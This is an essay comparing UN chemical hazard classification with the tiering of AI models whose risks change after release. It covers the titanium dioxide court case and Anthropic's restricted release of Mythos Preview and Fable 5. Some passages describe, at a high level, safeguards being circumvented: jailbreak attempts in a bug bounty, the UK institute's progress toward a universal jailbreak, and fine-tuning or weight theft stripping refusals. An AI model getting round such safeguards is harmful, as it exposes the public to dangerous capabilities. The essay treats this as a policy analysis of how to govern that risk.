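# What chemical hazard classification can teach the tiering of AI systems whose risks change after release

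## What is chemical hazard classification, and why compare it with AI tiers?

The Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS) is a United Nations scheme for sorting chemicals by the harm they can do and telling the people who handle them about it. It covers physical dangers such as explosion, health dangers such as poisoning and cancer, and environmental dangers. Each kind of danger is a hazard class, and most classes are divided by degree into hazard categories, with Category 1 the worst. Governments apply the scheme through their own laws, and suppliers do most of the sorting.

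AI developers and regulators have begun to sort models in a similar way, into tiers that carry heavier duties for more dangerous models. Keeping a model in the right tier is hard because what people know about it, and sometimes the model itself, keeps changing after release. Chemical regulators have faced a similar problem for decades. New studies show that an old product is more poisonous than anyone thought, companies blend substances that nobody has tested together, and countries adopt different parts of the same scheme.

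### From Rio to national law

Before the United Nations introduced the *Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)*, a chemical could be classified as flammable or cancer-causing in one country but not in another. Exporters needed large staffs of experts to write different labels for the same product, and many countries had no system at all. The tenth edition of the *GHS* (2023) gives these as the reasons for harmonizing. The mandate came from the 1992 United Nations Conference on Environment and Development in Rio de Janeiro, where governments agreed that a common system "should be available, if feasible, by the year 2000".

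The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) led the drafting of criteria for health and environmental hazards, and the International Labour Organization took charge of labels and data sheets. The drafters drew mainly on the law of the United States, Canada and the European Union, and on existing international transport rules, which helped with physical hazards. A UN committee approved the first version in December 2002, a little late, and the United Nations published it in 2003.

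A sub-committee of national experts revises the text every two years. It had 36 full members in March 2025, according to *Introduction to the GHS Sub-Committee Work, Updates (in General) and Latest Updates* by its secretary, García Couto (2025). The current eleventh edition was posted on the UN's website on 12 September 2025, according to *Breaking! The 11th Revised Edition of the UN GHS Officially Released* by the consultancy CIRS Group. García Couto's list of the main changes includes a category for substances that contribute to global warming and guidance on classifying skin sensitizers without animal tests. The list includes no changes to the chapters on scope, general method or acute toxicity, so the tenth edition's rules on those points probably still apply.

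The GHS has no legal force until a government writes it into law. The European Union did so in 2008 with its regulation on classification, labelling and packaging (CLP). In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) aligned its workplace Hazard Communication Standard with the GHS in 2012. For countries starting with less, *Model Legislation for the Implementation of the Globally Harmonized System* (2025), from the UN training institute UNITAR, provides a draft law, written first for the Caribbean. Progress has been slow. The 2002 Johannesburg summit set a goal of having the system fully working by 2008. The United Nations' *Work of the Committee of Experts on the Transport of Dangerous Goods* (2025) now cites a target of adoption by all governments by 2030.

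### How a supplier classifies a poison

To classify a chemical, a classifier finds the relevant data, reviews them to identify the chemical's hazards, and compares the data with agreed criteria to decide whether the chemical counts as hazardous and to what degree.

Acute toxicity by mouth is the easiest class to follow. The usual measurement is the dose that kills half of a group of test animals, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Classifiers rank chemicals by their acute toxicity estimate (ATE), and a lower ATE means a stronger poison. Cut-offs at 5, 50, 300, 2,000 and 5,000 mg/kg define five categories, each with its own label wording.

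| Category | Oral ATE (mg/kg) | Symbol | Signal word | Hazard statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to 5 | Skull and crossbones | Danger | Fatal if swallowed |
| 2 | over 5, up to 50 | Skull and crossbones | Danger | Fatal if swallowed |
| 3 | over 50, up to 300 | Skull and crossbones | Danger | Toxic if swallowed |
| 4 | over 300, up to 2,000 | Exclamation mark | Warning | Harmful if swallowed |
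| 5 | over 2,000, up to 5,000 | None | Warning | May be harmful if swallowed |

Suppose that, in the first step, the supplier of a solvent finds a study in which half the rats died at 200 mg/kg. In the second step, the supplier checks that the study is sound and that no other evidence, such as hospital reports of poisoning, points to a different conclusion. In the third, the supplier reads the category from the table. Because 200 lies between 50 and 300, the solvent goes into Category 3. For a person weighing 70 kilograms, the upper limit of Category 1 works out at 350 milligrams and that of Category 5 at 350 grams, though people do not always react as rats do.

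Labels leave out some of the information used to classify a substance. Categories 1 and 2 carry identical warnings, as the United Nations' *Corrigendum* (2016) to an earlier edition confirms, although a Category 1 poison may be ten or more times as strong as a Category 2 one. A substance at 290 mg/kg and another at 310 get different symbols, while one at 60 shares its category with the one at 290. Doe, Boobis and colleagues (2021) observe in *The codification of hazard and its impact on the hazard versus risk controversy* that any scheme that divides a continuum into categories has trouble at the boundaries, especially when there are only two categories.

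Doe and colleagues also point out that a category number does not always measure the same thing. In acute toxicity it measures potency, the dose needed to do harm. For cancer it measures the strength of the evidence. Category 1A holds substances known from human studies to cause cancer, Category 1B those presumed to do so from animal studies, and Category 2 those with less convincing evidence. Two substances can share a category even if the doses needed to cause tumours in animals differ by a factor of up to a billion. Doe and colleagues want regulators to grade carcinogens by potency and severity instead. One of them works for the pesticide maker Syngenta, and the position would suit the makers of weak carcinogens. They concede that a plain yes or no would make sense if no dose of a carcinogen were harmless, and part of their dispute with existing policy is about whether that is so. Anyone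 designing AI tiers must likewise choose whether a higher tier means that a model can do more harm or that its developer is more certain it can do some harm.

Someone who works for the manufacturer or importer usually performs the three steps. The UN text calls this self-classification, and one stated aim of the GHS is to be simple and transparent enough to allow it as far as possible. The system is only partly simple, because the criteria for many hazard classes are qualitative and two competent toxicologists can interpret the same studies differently.

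The GHS also does not require anyone to run tests, because it relies on existing data. Other laws may require new studies, as pesticide laws often do, but a supplier who finds no data on a hazard has nothing to compare with the criteria. A missing warning can therefore mean either that the chemical does not pose that hazard or that nobody has studied it. For mixtures, the supplier may base the classification on tests of similar mixtures or on what is known about the ingredients.

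Once a chemical has its category, it gets a label and a safety data sheet. The label carries the symbol, the signal word ("Danger" or the milder "Warning"), the hazard statement and advice on precautions. The safety data sheet is longer, with sixteen standard sections covering subjects such as composition, first aid, storage and disposal. Workers get training as well as the data sheet, firefighters need symbols they can read from a distance, and shoppers will probably see only the label.

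### Hazard, exposure and risk

Hazard in the GHS means the capacity to do harm, before anyone considers how likely the harm is. It depends on what the United Nations text calls intrinsic properties: the capacity to interfere with biological processes, to burn, to explode, to corrode. Risk enters only with exposure, and the text gives the relation as a formula:

hazard × exposure = risk

Treating risk as a product of hazard and exposure is a way of thinking more than a calculation, since neither factor has a unit. One can lower the risk by switching to a less hazardous chemical or by keeping people away from the one in use. Sealing a Category 1 poison in a drum reduces exposure, and so the risk, but doesn't change the poison's classification.

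The GHS grades the first factor and leaves most of the rest to others. It does not set exposure limits for workers or specify what governments should ban. For example, a patient prescribed a drug receives a leaflet about the risks at the prescribed dose, because a drug regulator has already judged that dose acceptable, but a worker who packs the same drug in a factory may need a data sheet on its hazards.

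In practice the separation is less strict, because lawmakers often tie consequences directly to the hazard category. European policy aims to replace hazardous chemicals with less hazardous ones, but Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment has warned that regulating by hazard alone would produce an arbitrary system. Doe and colleagues attribute much of this dispute to yes-or-no classification. If every substance in a class counts as equally hazardous, regulators have few options besides banning or allowing it.

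Writers on AI use the words "hazard" and "risk" less consistently. The EU's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. This fits the common understanding that *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers, 2024) describes, in which risk is the likelihood that a source of hazard turns into actual harm. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, also has a taxonomy of hazards, but it sorts the content of a chatbot's answers. Like the GHS, it "was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm".

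### What an AI tier is

An AI tier is a level that a developer or regulator assigns to a model based on its dangerous capabilities or risk, and each tier carries set duties or safeguards. In *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix*, Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2023) reviewed ways of classifying AI systems and found three basic designs. A switch gives a yes or no, a ladder ranks systems by risk, and a matrix combines several dimensions. AI tiers form a ladder, while the GHS is more like a set of ladders, one for each hazard class, so a chemical can be at the top of one and absent from another. Mökander and colleagues also argue that a good classification should be fit for its purpose, simple and clear, and stable over time. Stability is the difficult requirement for AI, because a scheme that never reclassified models after release would soon be inaccurate as their risks changed.

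Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has the best-known company system of AI tiers. It introduced its AI Safety Levels in 2023, loosely modeling them on the biosafety levels used in microbiology laboratories. The Future of Life Institute (2023), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, based a proposal for government regulation on those early levels and set developers' duties by level. Level 1 covers systems with no meaningful potential for catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess, and carries no duties. Level 2 covers systems with early signs of dangerous capability, such as a model that gives instructions for a biological weapon which are too unreliable to be useful or no better than a search engine's. The developer of a Level 2 system would have to register with a national authority and undergo safety audits. Anthropic has since revised its own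 policy several times, but in late 2026 it was still judging new models against thresholds of dangerous capability.

The post *Biosafety Regulations (BMBL) and their relevance for AI* cites the American biosafety manual's advice to impose stricter safeguards than may be necessary when data on an organism are insufficient. Anthropic did something similar in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under Level 3 protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The GHS has no such rule, so a supplier equally uncertain about a chemical would generally have no grounds to classify it.

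The European Union's AI Act sorts general-purpose models, which can serve many different tasks, into two tiers. *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) describes the upper tier, models with systemic risk, as a narrower group with high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that a model belongs there once its training passes a set amount of computation, and the European Commission can also designate models. Duties for both tiers have applied since August 2025, but they differ sharply after release, as *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (CERRE, 2025) sets out. Providers of models with systemic risk must monitor them on the market and report serious incidents. Providers of other general-purpose models have no comparable duties, and the Act does not require them and the businesses that build on their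 models to tell each other about serious incidents. Evidence that a model belongs in the upper tier may therefore never reach anyone who can move it there.

The evidence also differs. A rat study measures death directly, though not in humans. AI testers do not carry out a biological attack to see whether a model helps, and *AI Safety Evaluations*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls many of the available measures proxies and "imperfect measures of risk". A tester might compare how often people complete a related task with and without a model. The tier then depends a good deal on which task the tester chooses.

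A model's risk can change after its release in three ways. First, someone may discover a capability that the developer's tests missed, perhaps by putting more effort into elicitation, the work of bringing out what a model can do. Second, fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, can add a dangerous capability or uncover one that was already there. Third, people can combine models so that together they do what none of them would do alone.

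Chemistry has a rough counterpart for each. A new toxicity study can reveal a hazard that an old substance always had. Fine-tuning somewhat resembles a chemical reaction during manufacture, and the GHS requires a new evaluation whenever a reaction yields a new product. Combined models can be compared to mixtures, which the GHS defines as substances put together without reacting.

### Earlier comparisons

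Few people have explored these parallels. The most direct attempt is a short blog post by Leigh Dodds (2020), *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?*, which he calls a thought experiment and "not a detailed or well-research proposal". It discusses the law on registering substances, chiefly the EU's REACH regulation, which requires companies to register chemicals that they make or import in quantity. Under REACH's principle of "no data, no market", the company has to show that its substance is safe. Companies registering the same substance share their data to avoid repeating animal tests unnecessarily. American law lets the firm that paid for a study charge later users of it.

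Dodds suggests similar duties for well-defined uses of AI such as facial recognition and self-driving vehicles. Developers would register their systems with standard documentation, test them by agreed protocols, and share data and costs. Dodds notes several difficulties, including that AI data are often personal and that it might be better to ban some uses than to register them. The proposal borrows from chemical law the duty to produce evidence, which the GHS does not impose, but it has no equivalent of hazard categories and no rule for changing them.

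Engineers at the software company Red Hat make a more developed proposal in *Blueprints of Trust* (2025). They complain that system cards, the documents in which developers describe an AI system and its safety tests, follow no common format and seldom record what went wrong after release. Their Hazard-Aware System Card would be a machine-readable file, updated over time, that describes the system's components, logs known hazards with the safeguards against each, and lists the problems fixed in every version. Each hazard would get an identifier, modeled on the public numbering of software vulnerabilities.

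They illustrate this with an imaginary health chatbot. Monitoring shows that users are getting plausible but dangerous medical advice from it. The safety team logs the hazard as ASH-2025-0142, engineers strengthen a filter, and the company publishes version 1.3 of the card, which records the hazard and the fix. Until a central body exists to number hazards, companies would number their own. The engineers who proposed this admit it could lead to confusion and overlapping identifiers, but they prefer it to having no identifiers.

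This proposal mentions chemistry only in its glossary, which likens an ordinary model card to food labels and a material safety data sheet. The comparison is fair, and a data sheet that includes its revision history would be useful. But the proposed card does not grade anything, and the chatbot in the example never has a tier, only a longer record. The proposal also uses "hazard" differently from the GHS, to mean behaviour or output outside the system's intended scope, with a probability score attached. In the GHS, a pesticide that kills as its maker intended is still hazardous, and probability is part of risk, not hazard.

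The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* draws on the history of American risk assessment. In the 1970s, federal agencies reached very different estimates of risk from the same studies because they made different assumptions about low doses. In response, a 1983 National Research Council report, nicknamed the Red Book, divided risk assessment into four stages (identifying the hazard, relating dose to response, assessing exposure, and characterizing the risk) and firmly separated it from deciding what to do about the risk. The essay argues that AI needs the same separation, because the choice of evaluation method can determine in advance whether a model looks fit for release. This is a good argument, and it bears on who should set a tier. The essay also acknowledges that the Red Book left the scientific disputes unresolved but gave people clearer terms for discussing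 them.

Other works mention chemicals in passing. *AI Model Registries* (2024), which proposes national registers of models, lists a guide to REACH in its references. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, compares harmful algorithms with small amounts of lead in food, which do real damage that no single consumer can perceive. *MolSafeEval* (2026) sorts 68 of the GHS's hazard statement codes into five levels, but uses them to grade molecules that AI systems design, not the systems themselves.

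No one seems to have fully compared the GHS with AI tiers. The forever-chemicals essay raises the obvious objection that the set of chemicals to regulate is reasonably finite, while the number of AI models keeps growing and small changes can alter how safe they are. The parts of the GHS on changed evidence and untested mixtures come closest to addressing this problem, but neither the essay nor Dodds discusses them.

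## Is a dangerous capability a property of the model, as toxicity is of a substance?

The GHS rules on new evidence and on mixtures are both based on the assumption that a hazard belongs to the chemical itself. Classification under the GHS depends only on intrinsic properties, so a supplier cannot move a solvent from Category 3 to Category 4 by restricting sales to trained chemists.

If a dangerous capability is a property of the model, as toxicity is of a substance, a tester can measure the model once and the result will hold wherever people use it. If not, a tier has to describe something larger, such as the model together with its filters and users. Even in chemistry, it is hard to say which hazards belong to the substance itself. The European Union's courts heard a dispute partly about this question, over the white pigment titanium dioxide, but the case ended in 2025 without resolving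 it.

### Where the GHS bends its own rule

The UN text's list of principles has a looser wording, in which classification refers "principally" to hazards that arise from intrinsic properties. Some hazard classes fit only this looser wording. Gases under pressure have their own class, although the pressure comes from filling the cylinder. A cylinder of nitrogen can burst, though the same gas makes up most of the air. Another class covers substances that emit flammable gases in contact with water. The reaction produces the gas that burns, so a drum of the substance that stays dry may never emit any.

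Conversely, a supplier need not classify a substance if conclusive experimental data show that it is not biologically available, meaning roughly that living things do not take it up in a form that can affect them. This question arises with some metals and polymers. The data must come from internationally accepted test methods. The exemption depends on how the substance behaves in the body, not on how carefully people handle it.

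Dilution and packaging can change physical hazards too. Manufacturers wet or dilute some explosives to suppress their explosive properties. The resulting products have their own hazard class, desensitized explosives, so anyone who handles them still learns that they contain an explosive.

In practice, "intrinsic" covers the effects a chemical has in the form people encounter, including some that occur only on contact with another substance. It is less clear whether the term also covers harm that comes from the form alone.

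### The titanium dioxide case

Titanium dioxide is the white pigment in many paints, plastics, medicines and toys. In May 2016 ANSES, the French agency for food, environmental and occupational health, proposed that the EU classify it as a Category 1B carcinogen by inhalation. In September 2017 the risk assessment committee of the European Chemicals Agency chose the milder Category 2, for suspected carcinogens. The European Commission adopted Category 2 in a regulation dated October 2019, but only for powders in which at least 1% of the particles measure 10 micrometres or less across, small enough for people to breathe in.

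The decisive evidence was the Heinrich study, in which animals that inhaled the dust developed lung tumours. The proposed explanation is lung overload, in which particles build up faster than the lungs can clear them, causing chronic inflammation and then tumours. The Commission accepted that the hazard arose this way. In a note to the classification, reproduced in the General Court of the European Union's *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission* (2022), it explained that the hazard arises at quantities that significantly impair the lungs' ability to clear particles. It added that this described the toxicity and was not a criterion for classification.

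Manufacturers, importers and users of the pigment sued, and in November 2022 the General Court, the lower of the two courts that heard the case, annulled the classification. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019* (2022) summarizes the General Court's two reasons.

One was about how the committee calculated the degree of dust overload in the animals' lungs, since too much would make the study unreliable. The committee had used the density of single particles of titanium dioxide. But the particles tend to clump, and clumps are less dense than the particles in them, so the same weight of dust takes up more room. The committee had not allowed for this, and the General Court held that its finding of an acceptable overload was implausible.

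The other reason was the meaning of "intrinsic". EU law allows regulators to classify a substance as a carcinogen only if it has the intrinsic property to cause cancer, but does not define "intrinsic". The judges read the word literally, as referring to the properties a substance has "in and of itself". The committee had described this hazard as "non-intrinsic in a classical sense". In the judges' view, the danger came only from certain particles, in a certain form, size and quantity, and only in overloaded lungs. The Commission's side pointed to other substances that regulators had classified taking particle size into account, but the judges replied that in those cases properties specific to the substance had been decisive.

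The argument from quantity is weak. Every poison needs a sufficient dose, so if that meant a hazard was not intrinsic, regulators would have almost nothing to classify. The General Court made a better argument when it observed that other poorly soluble dusts of low toxicity have the same effect. This suggests that the tumours come from breathing fine dust and have little to do with the chemistry of titanium dioxide. It still seems reasonable to warn people about the dust, much as the GHS does for any gas in a pressurized cylinder.

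France and the Commission appealed. Advocate General Ćapeta, who advised the Court of Justice before it ruled, sided with them in February 2025. Kila (2025) sets out her opinion in *Titanium Dioxide*, an article for industry from the law firm Fieldfisher. Ćapeta argued that intrinsic properties should include hazards that come from a specific form, physical state or use, that this reading fits the GHS, and that a narrower one would weaken the protection of health. She wrote that the courts "are not scientists and cannot become scientists," and thought that the General Court had overstepped by replacing the committee's scientific judgment with its own.

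The Court of Justice dismissed the appeals on 1 August 2025. *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) summarises its reasons. The court agreed with Ćapeta that the General Court should not have decided for itself which density was right, because that required a scientific assessment. But it upheld the annulment because the committee had not taken all the relevant factors into account. According to Kila, the judges found nothing in the committee's opinion to show that it had considered clumping when it chose the standard density, and they did not accept scientific uncertainty as an excuse. The judges also rejected Ćapeta's view that treating one study as decisive conflicts with the weight-of-evidence approach, under which assessors judge all the results together but may give some evidence more weight than the rest.

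The Court of Justice neither endorsed nor rejected the General Court's reading of "intrinsic", which remains the view of a lower court. The General Court had discussed the term only for completeness, so the annulment stood whether or not that reading was right.

Nobody showed that the dust is harmless. The Dutch public health institute RIVM (2025) still supports the classification as a precaution, because it cannot rule out lung tumours in people exposed to large amounts. Scientists disagree about whether the effect in rats would occur in humans, who may never inhale enough dust to reach overload. Under the GHS, a substance should not be classified if the mechanism clearly does not apply to humans, and doubt about whether it applies may justify a lower category. The dispute might have gone better if it had been about whether the rat results apply to people rather than about the word "intrinsic".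 RIVM, however, would have liked the court to examine the term.

### What a model can do depends on how people run it

An AI model is a large file of numbers that does nothing until someone runs it. Its capabilities then depend on the prompt, the tools it can use, the computing time it gets for each task, and the user's skill. Anthropic gave several examples when it released Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models, in June 2026. Earlier Claude models struggled to play the video game Pokémon FireRed even with helper software that gave them maps and other information, while Fable 5 finished it from screenshots alone. When Anthropic let its models keep notes in a file while playing another game, Slay the Spire, the notes helped Fable 5 three times as much as they helped the older Claude Opus 4.8. Testing without the notes file would have underestimated both models, especially Fable 5.

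User skill is harder to separate out. Anthropic reports that its protein designers used Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5, to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. They were experts with specialist software, so the figure gives little idea of what a novice could do with the same model. A tier based on how much a model helps novices would need a different experiment.

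Capability can still be a property of the model. Toxicity also depends on conditions, including the species, the route of exposure and the dose. The United Nations text deals with this by calling for standardized test conditions, so that other laboratories can reproduce the results. AI testers could likewise specify the tools, the computing budget and the kind of user in advance, and define capability as what the model does under those conditions.

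The comparison holds only up to a point. A substance's toxicity to rats does not change from year to year, but a model can become more capable after release, without any change to its parameters, because the software around it keeps improving. The choice of test conditions is also open to dispute, as the choice of density was for titanium dioxide. The Court of Justice's demand for reasons would suit AI testing well, so a developer who tests a model with few tools and little computing time should have to show that it considered the alternatives and explain why it rejected them.

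### Model, system or expected harm

Suppose a model can find and exploit software flaws, and its developer runs a filter that stops most users from accessing this capability. A regulator could assign a tier to the model with the filter off, to the whole system that customers use, or to the harm the regulator expects.

The main reason to tier the bare model is that it can be separated from its safeguards. A thief who copies the parameters does not get the filter, which runs separately on the company's servers, and fine-tuning can remove the refusals the developer trained into the model. The developer may also sell the same model to different customers on different terms. A tier for the bare model would cover all these cases, and it would not have to change each time an engineer adjusted the filter.

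Critics can object that hardly anyone uses a bare model, so a tier based on it would exaggerate the danger from the product on sale. It might also discourage spending on safeguards, because a better filter would never earn a lower tier. Chemical regulation offers a partial answer, because a stronger drum doesn't move a chemical into a less severe hazard category, but suppliers still have reasons to buy strong drums. Other laws limit exposure, and accidents are expensive. AI regulators could similarly keep the tier fixed and relax some duties for developers with good safeguards.

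Tiering the deployed system brings the tier closer to what people encounter. It would also catch dangers that a test of the bare model might miss, because tools can make a system more capable than the model inside it. The EU's classification of titanium dioxide was similar in that it applied to powders people could inhale, not to the pigment in every form. But AI systems change all the time. A company could lower the tier of its most dangerous model by adding a filter and raise it again by switching the filter off. Supporters of system tiers can fairly answer that a material change should trigger a new test, but the regulator then has to decide which changes are material and pay for a lot of testing.

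People ultimately want to reduce expected harm, which depends on things that capability tests don't measure. A model that finds software flaws may do more good than harm if its users repair them. Two equally capable models can pose very different risks if one has fifty vetted users and the other has fifty million anonymous ones. Even the GHS allows some consideration of expected harm. Some countries base consumer labels on the likelihood of injury, and an annex to the UN text explains how to do this. Other countries hold that consumers have a right to know about the hazard itself.

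Setting tiers by expected harm requires estimates of likelihood, which need a record of past injuries or at least a good model of exposure. Regulators have some of this evidence for household cleaners but almost none for rare and catastrophic misuse of AI, so an expected-harm tier would rest largely on forecasts, many of them from the company that wants to sell the product. Capability tiers involve forecasts too, because someone has to decide which capabilities are dangerous enough to test for, but people can repeat a capability test and check the result. It makes more sense to use expected harm to decide what duties should follow from a tier than to set the tier.

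### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but decided not to make it generally available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that in tests the model could, without human help, find and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. Defenders can use this ability to repair software, and attackers can use it to break in. Anthropic therefore gave access only to organizations that maintain important software, on terms that limited them to cybersecurity work.

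The restriction reduced exposure without changing the model, as a sealed drum reduces exposure to a chemical without changing its toxicity. It also did not come from a tier. Anthropic states that its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its capability thresholds, did not require it to hold the model back. The company judged the catastrophic risks it assessed under the policy, from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated AI research, to be low. A different danger mattered most in the release decision, and an outsider who read only the policy's conclusions would not have guessed that the company was about to withhold a model for the first time.

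In June Anthropic released two products built on the same model, Fable 5 for the general public and Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The products differ in their safeguards. Separate AI systems check requests to Fable 5. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or one that looks like an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competitor, the older and less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that in the rest Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5.

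Journalists described the arrangement differently. The headline of Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) suggests that the model lacks these capabilities, though the article describes guardrails that block them. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* could make readers think Anthropic had trained a different model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) correctly stated that the underlying model was the same. A single tier for "Fable 5" would risk the same confusion, because readers would not know whether it described the model alone or the model with its filters.

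The safeguards did well in the tests that Anthropic reported. With the filters on, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of offensive cyber tasks, although nobody in that test tried to get round the filters. Participants in a bug bounty lasting more than 1,000 hours did try, and found no universal jailbreak (a method that defeats the safeguards in all cases). But the UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in brief early testing. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

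The GHS comes closest to supporting the view that a safeguard of this kind lowers the hazard, and not only the exposure, in its exemption for substances that are not biologically available. A capability that no user can reach would be harmless in much the same way as a metal that the body cannot absorb. But the exemption requires conclusive data, and failing to find a jailbreak in 1,000 hours is not conclusive. Attackers also have good reasons to keep looking for ways past a filter, and the absorption of a metal involves no such search.

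The safeguard's location also matters. Fable 5's filters are separate from the model, so they work like packaging, and someone who stole the parameters would have the model without them. Refusals that a developer trains into the model are more like the water in a desensitized explosive, because they are part of the product but someone may be able to remove them. A model is less hazardous in the GHS sense only if it never learned the dangerous skill, or has lost it in a way that further training cannot easily reverse. The filters on Fable 5 should therefore count towards a tier for the system but not change the model's own tier.

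### Recording a tier with safeguards and one without

A record in two parts would avoid having to choose. One entry would give the model's tier with its safeguards removed, under stated test conditions, and the other would give the tier of the system that a particular group of users can reach. Each entry would need a line for every kind of danger. Anthropic's June announcement described three versions of one model:

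| Version | Users | Cyber safeguards | Biology and chemistry safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | General public | On | On |
| Mythos 5 | Cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers | Lifted | On |
| Biology access programme (planned) | Selected life science researchers | On | Lifted |

All three versions would share the same entry for the bare model. In the second entry, Mythos 5 would have a higher cyber tier than the public version, and the biology programme would have a higher biology tier. Fable 5's second entry could not fall below the tier of Opus 4.8, since that model answers when a filter works.

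The gap between the model tier and the system tier shows how much depends on the safeguards, and therefore what risk people would face if a filter failed. A model with a high model tier and a low system tier needs strong protection against theft, while one that is low on both needs much less. For open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the two tiers should normally be the same, because users can run the model without the developer's filters and may be able to train its refusals away.

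A regulator could also use the record to decide which tests to repeat. When a developer changes a filter, only the system needs a new test. When someone discovers a new capability, the entry for the model has to change, and the system keeps its tier only if the existing filters cover that capability.

Developers already collect some of the evidence for both entries. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview reports most results for the final model with its safeguards, but the assessments under the company's scaling policy also draw on a "helpful only" version without safeguards. Publishing the two sets of results side by side would require little extra testing, at least for the dangers the company already assesses both ways.

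One objection to publishing both tiers is that thieves can learn from a high tier for the bare model which parameters are worth stealing, although they can already learn this when a developer announces that a model is too dangerous for general release. Another is that customers may look only at the lower tier. A regulator could require developers to print the two tiers together and to list beside the lower one the date of the last test, the hours testers spent attacking the safeguards, and anything they found.

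## How is a chemical reclassified when new toxicity data arrive?

A supplier can usually move a chemical to another category without a government ruling. It compares a new study with the classification criteria and changes the label if the category changes. Governments set the deadlines, and in the European Union they can also write a substance's classification into law, which requires every supplier to use the same category. The legal route is slow. For TPO, an ingredient of nail gels, it took more than five years from the formal proposal to legal effect.

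### The supplier's duty to update

In the tenth edition of the GHS, the United Nations expects every national system to have a way to get labels and data sheets updated when new information appears. Section 1.4.7 offers a model procedure, which isn't binding unless a government adopts something similar. The main changes announced for the eleventh edition concern other subjects, so the procedure is probably unchanged.

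Suppliers should act on any "new and significant" information they receive about a hazard. Information is significant if it changes the chemical's classification, and therefore its label. Information about the chemical or its control measures is also significant if it may affect the safety data sheet. The duty to revise data sheets is therefore much wider than the duty to revise labels.

The solvent went into Category 3 because half the rats in a study died at 200 mg/kg. If a better study finds that the figure is 40, the solvent moves to Category 2 and its label changes from "Toxic if swallowed" to "Fatal if swallowed", as does its data sheet. If the figure is 120, the solvent keeps its category and label, but the data sheet should give the new figure. The UN text gives the example of a newly published report of harm from long-term exposure that does not yet justify a different category.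 A factory doctor who reads the data sheet could learn of the suspected harm years before any warning about it appears on the drum.

The supplier should make the change promptly. The GHS sets no deadline, but governments may. Pesticides are an exception in many countries because the authority that approves the product also approves its label, so the manufacturer cannot change it alone. The pesticide's transport label should still change as soon as the information arrives.

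A supplier who never reads the scientific literature might receive no new information. The GHS therefore adds a periodic review, in which suppliers search hazard databases for anything they have missed, even if nobody has reported a problem. Governments that set an interval typically choose three to five years from the date the supplier first prepared the documents.

A weakness of this procedure is that a supplier can't tell whether a study is significant without doing much of the work of reclassifying the chemical. The supplier also has a financial interest in the answer, since it pays for the new labels and may lose customers because of them.

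### When studies disagree

When new toxicity data arrive, there is usually already other evidence about the chemical, such as an older study with a different result or twenty years of factory use with no reported injuries. For some hazard classes, classification depends only on whether the data meet the criteria. For the others, the GHS calls for a weight-of-evidence assessment that covers laboratory tests on cells, animal studies, research on exposed people, medical case reports and results for related chemicals.

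Good human data generally take precedence over other data. But testing chemicals on people merely to identify a hazard is generally unacceptable, so most human evidence comes from workplaces, accidents and poisonings, and it is patchy. Studies of workers can also be too small to detect a rare effect. If a chemical injures one in every 1,000 people who work with it, a study of 500 such workers would have about a 61% chance of finding no injuries.

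A lack of observed harm in people does not necessarily cancel a positive result from a well-conducted animal study. Assessors have to consider how good both sets of data are and how often the effect would be expected to occur. OSHA's *Health Hazard Criteria (Mandatory)*, the American version of the rule, also requires them to consider the studies' statistical power. Similarly, under the GHS chapter on eye damage, an absence of incidents in accident records is not in itself evidence that a chemical is safe. A poison centre knows how many people called about a cleaning product, but not how many, if any, splashed it in their eyes.

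Under the GHS, a single positive study can justify classification if it followed good scientific principles and its result is statistically and biologically significant. The GHS has no matching rule for removing a classification on the basis of one good negative study. This asymmetry makes sense when the possible harm is serious and few people have looked for it. It works less well for heavily studied chemicals. If 20 laboratories independently test a harmless substance, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance that at least one reports an effect is about 64%.

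The rules give some protection against such flukes because they require biological significance and permit classification on a single positive study without compelling it. Much still depends on the assessor's judgment, and competent authorities have interpreted the same evidence on the weedkiller glyphosate differently. In the titanium dioxide case, the EU's highest court upheld a lower court's annulment of the classification because the experts had not taken all the relevant factors into account.

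When acute toxicity results exist for several animal species, OSHA expects suppliers to use scientific judgement to choose the most appropriate one, which is not automatically the lowest. A supplier with one result at 200 mg/kg and another at 40 mg/kg must therefore have a reason for choosing between them, and can't keep the older figure just because it is already on the label.

### Deadlines in the United States and the European Union

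OSHA's Hazard Communication Standard gives American manufacturers, importers and employers three months to add significant new hazard information to a data sheet and six months to revise a label. Both periods begin when the company becomes aware of the information.

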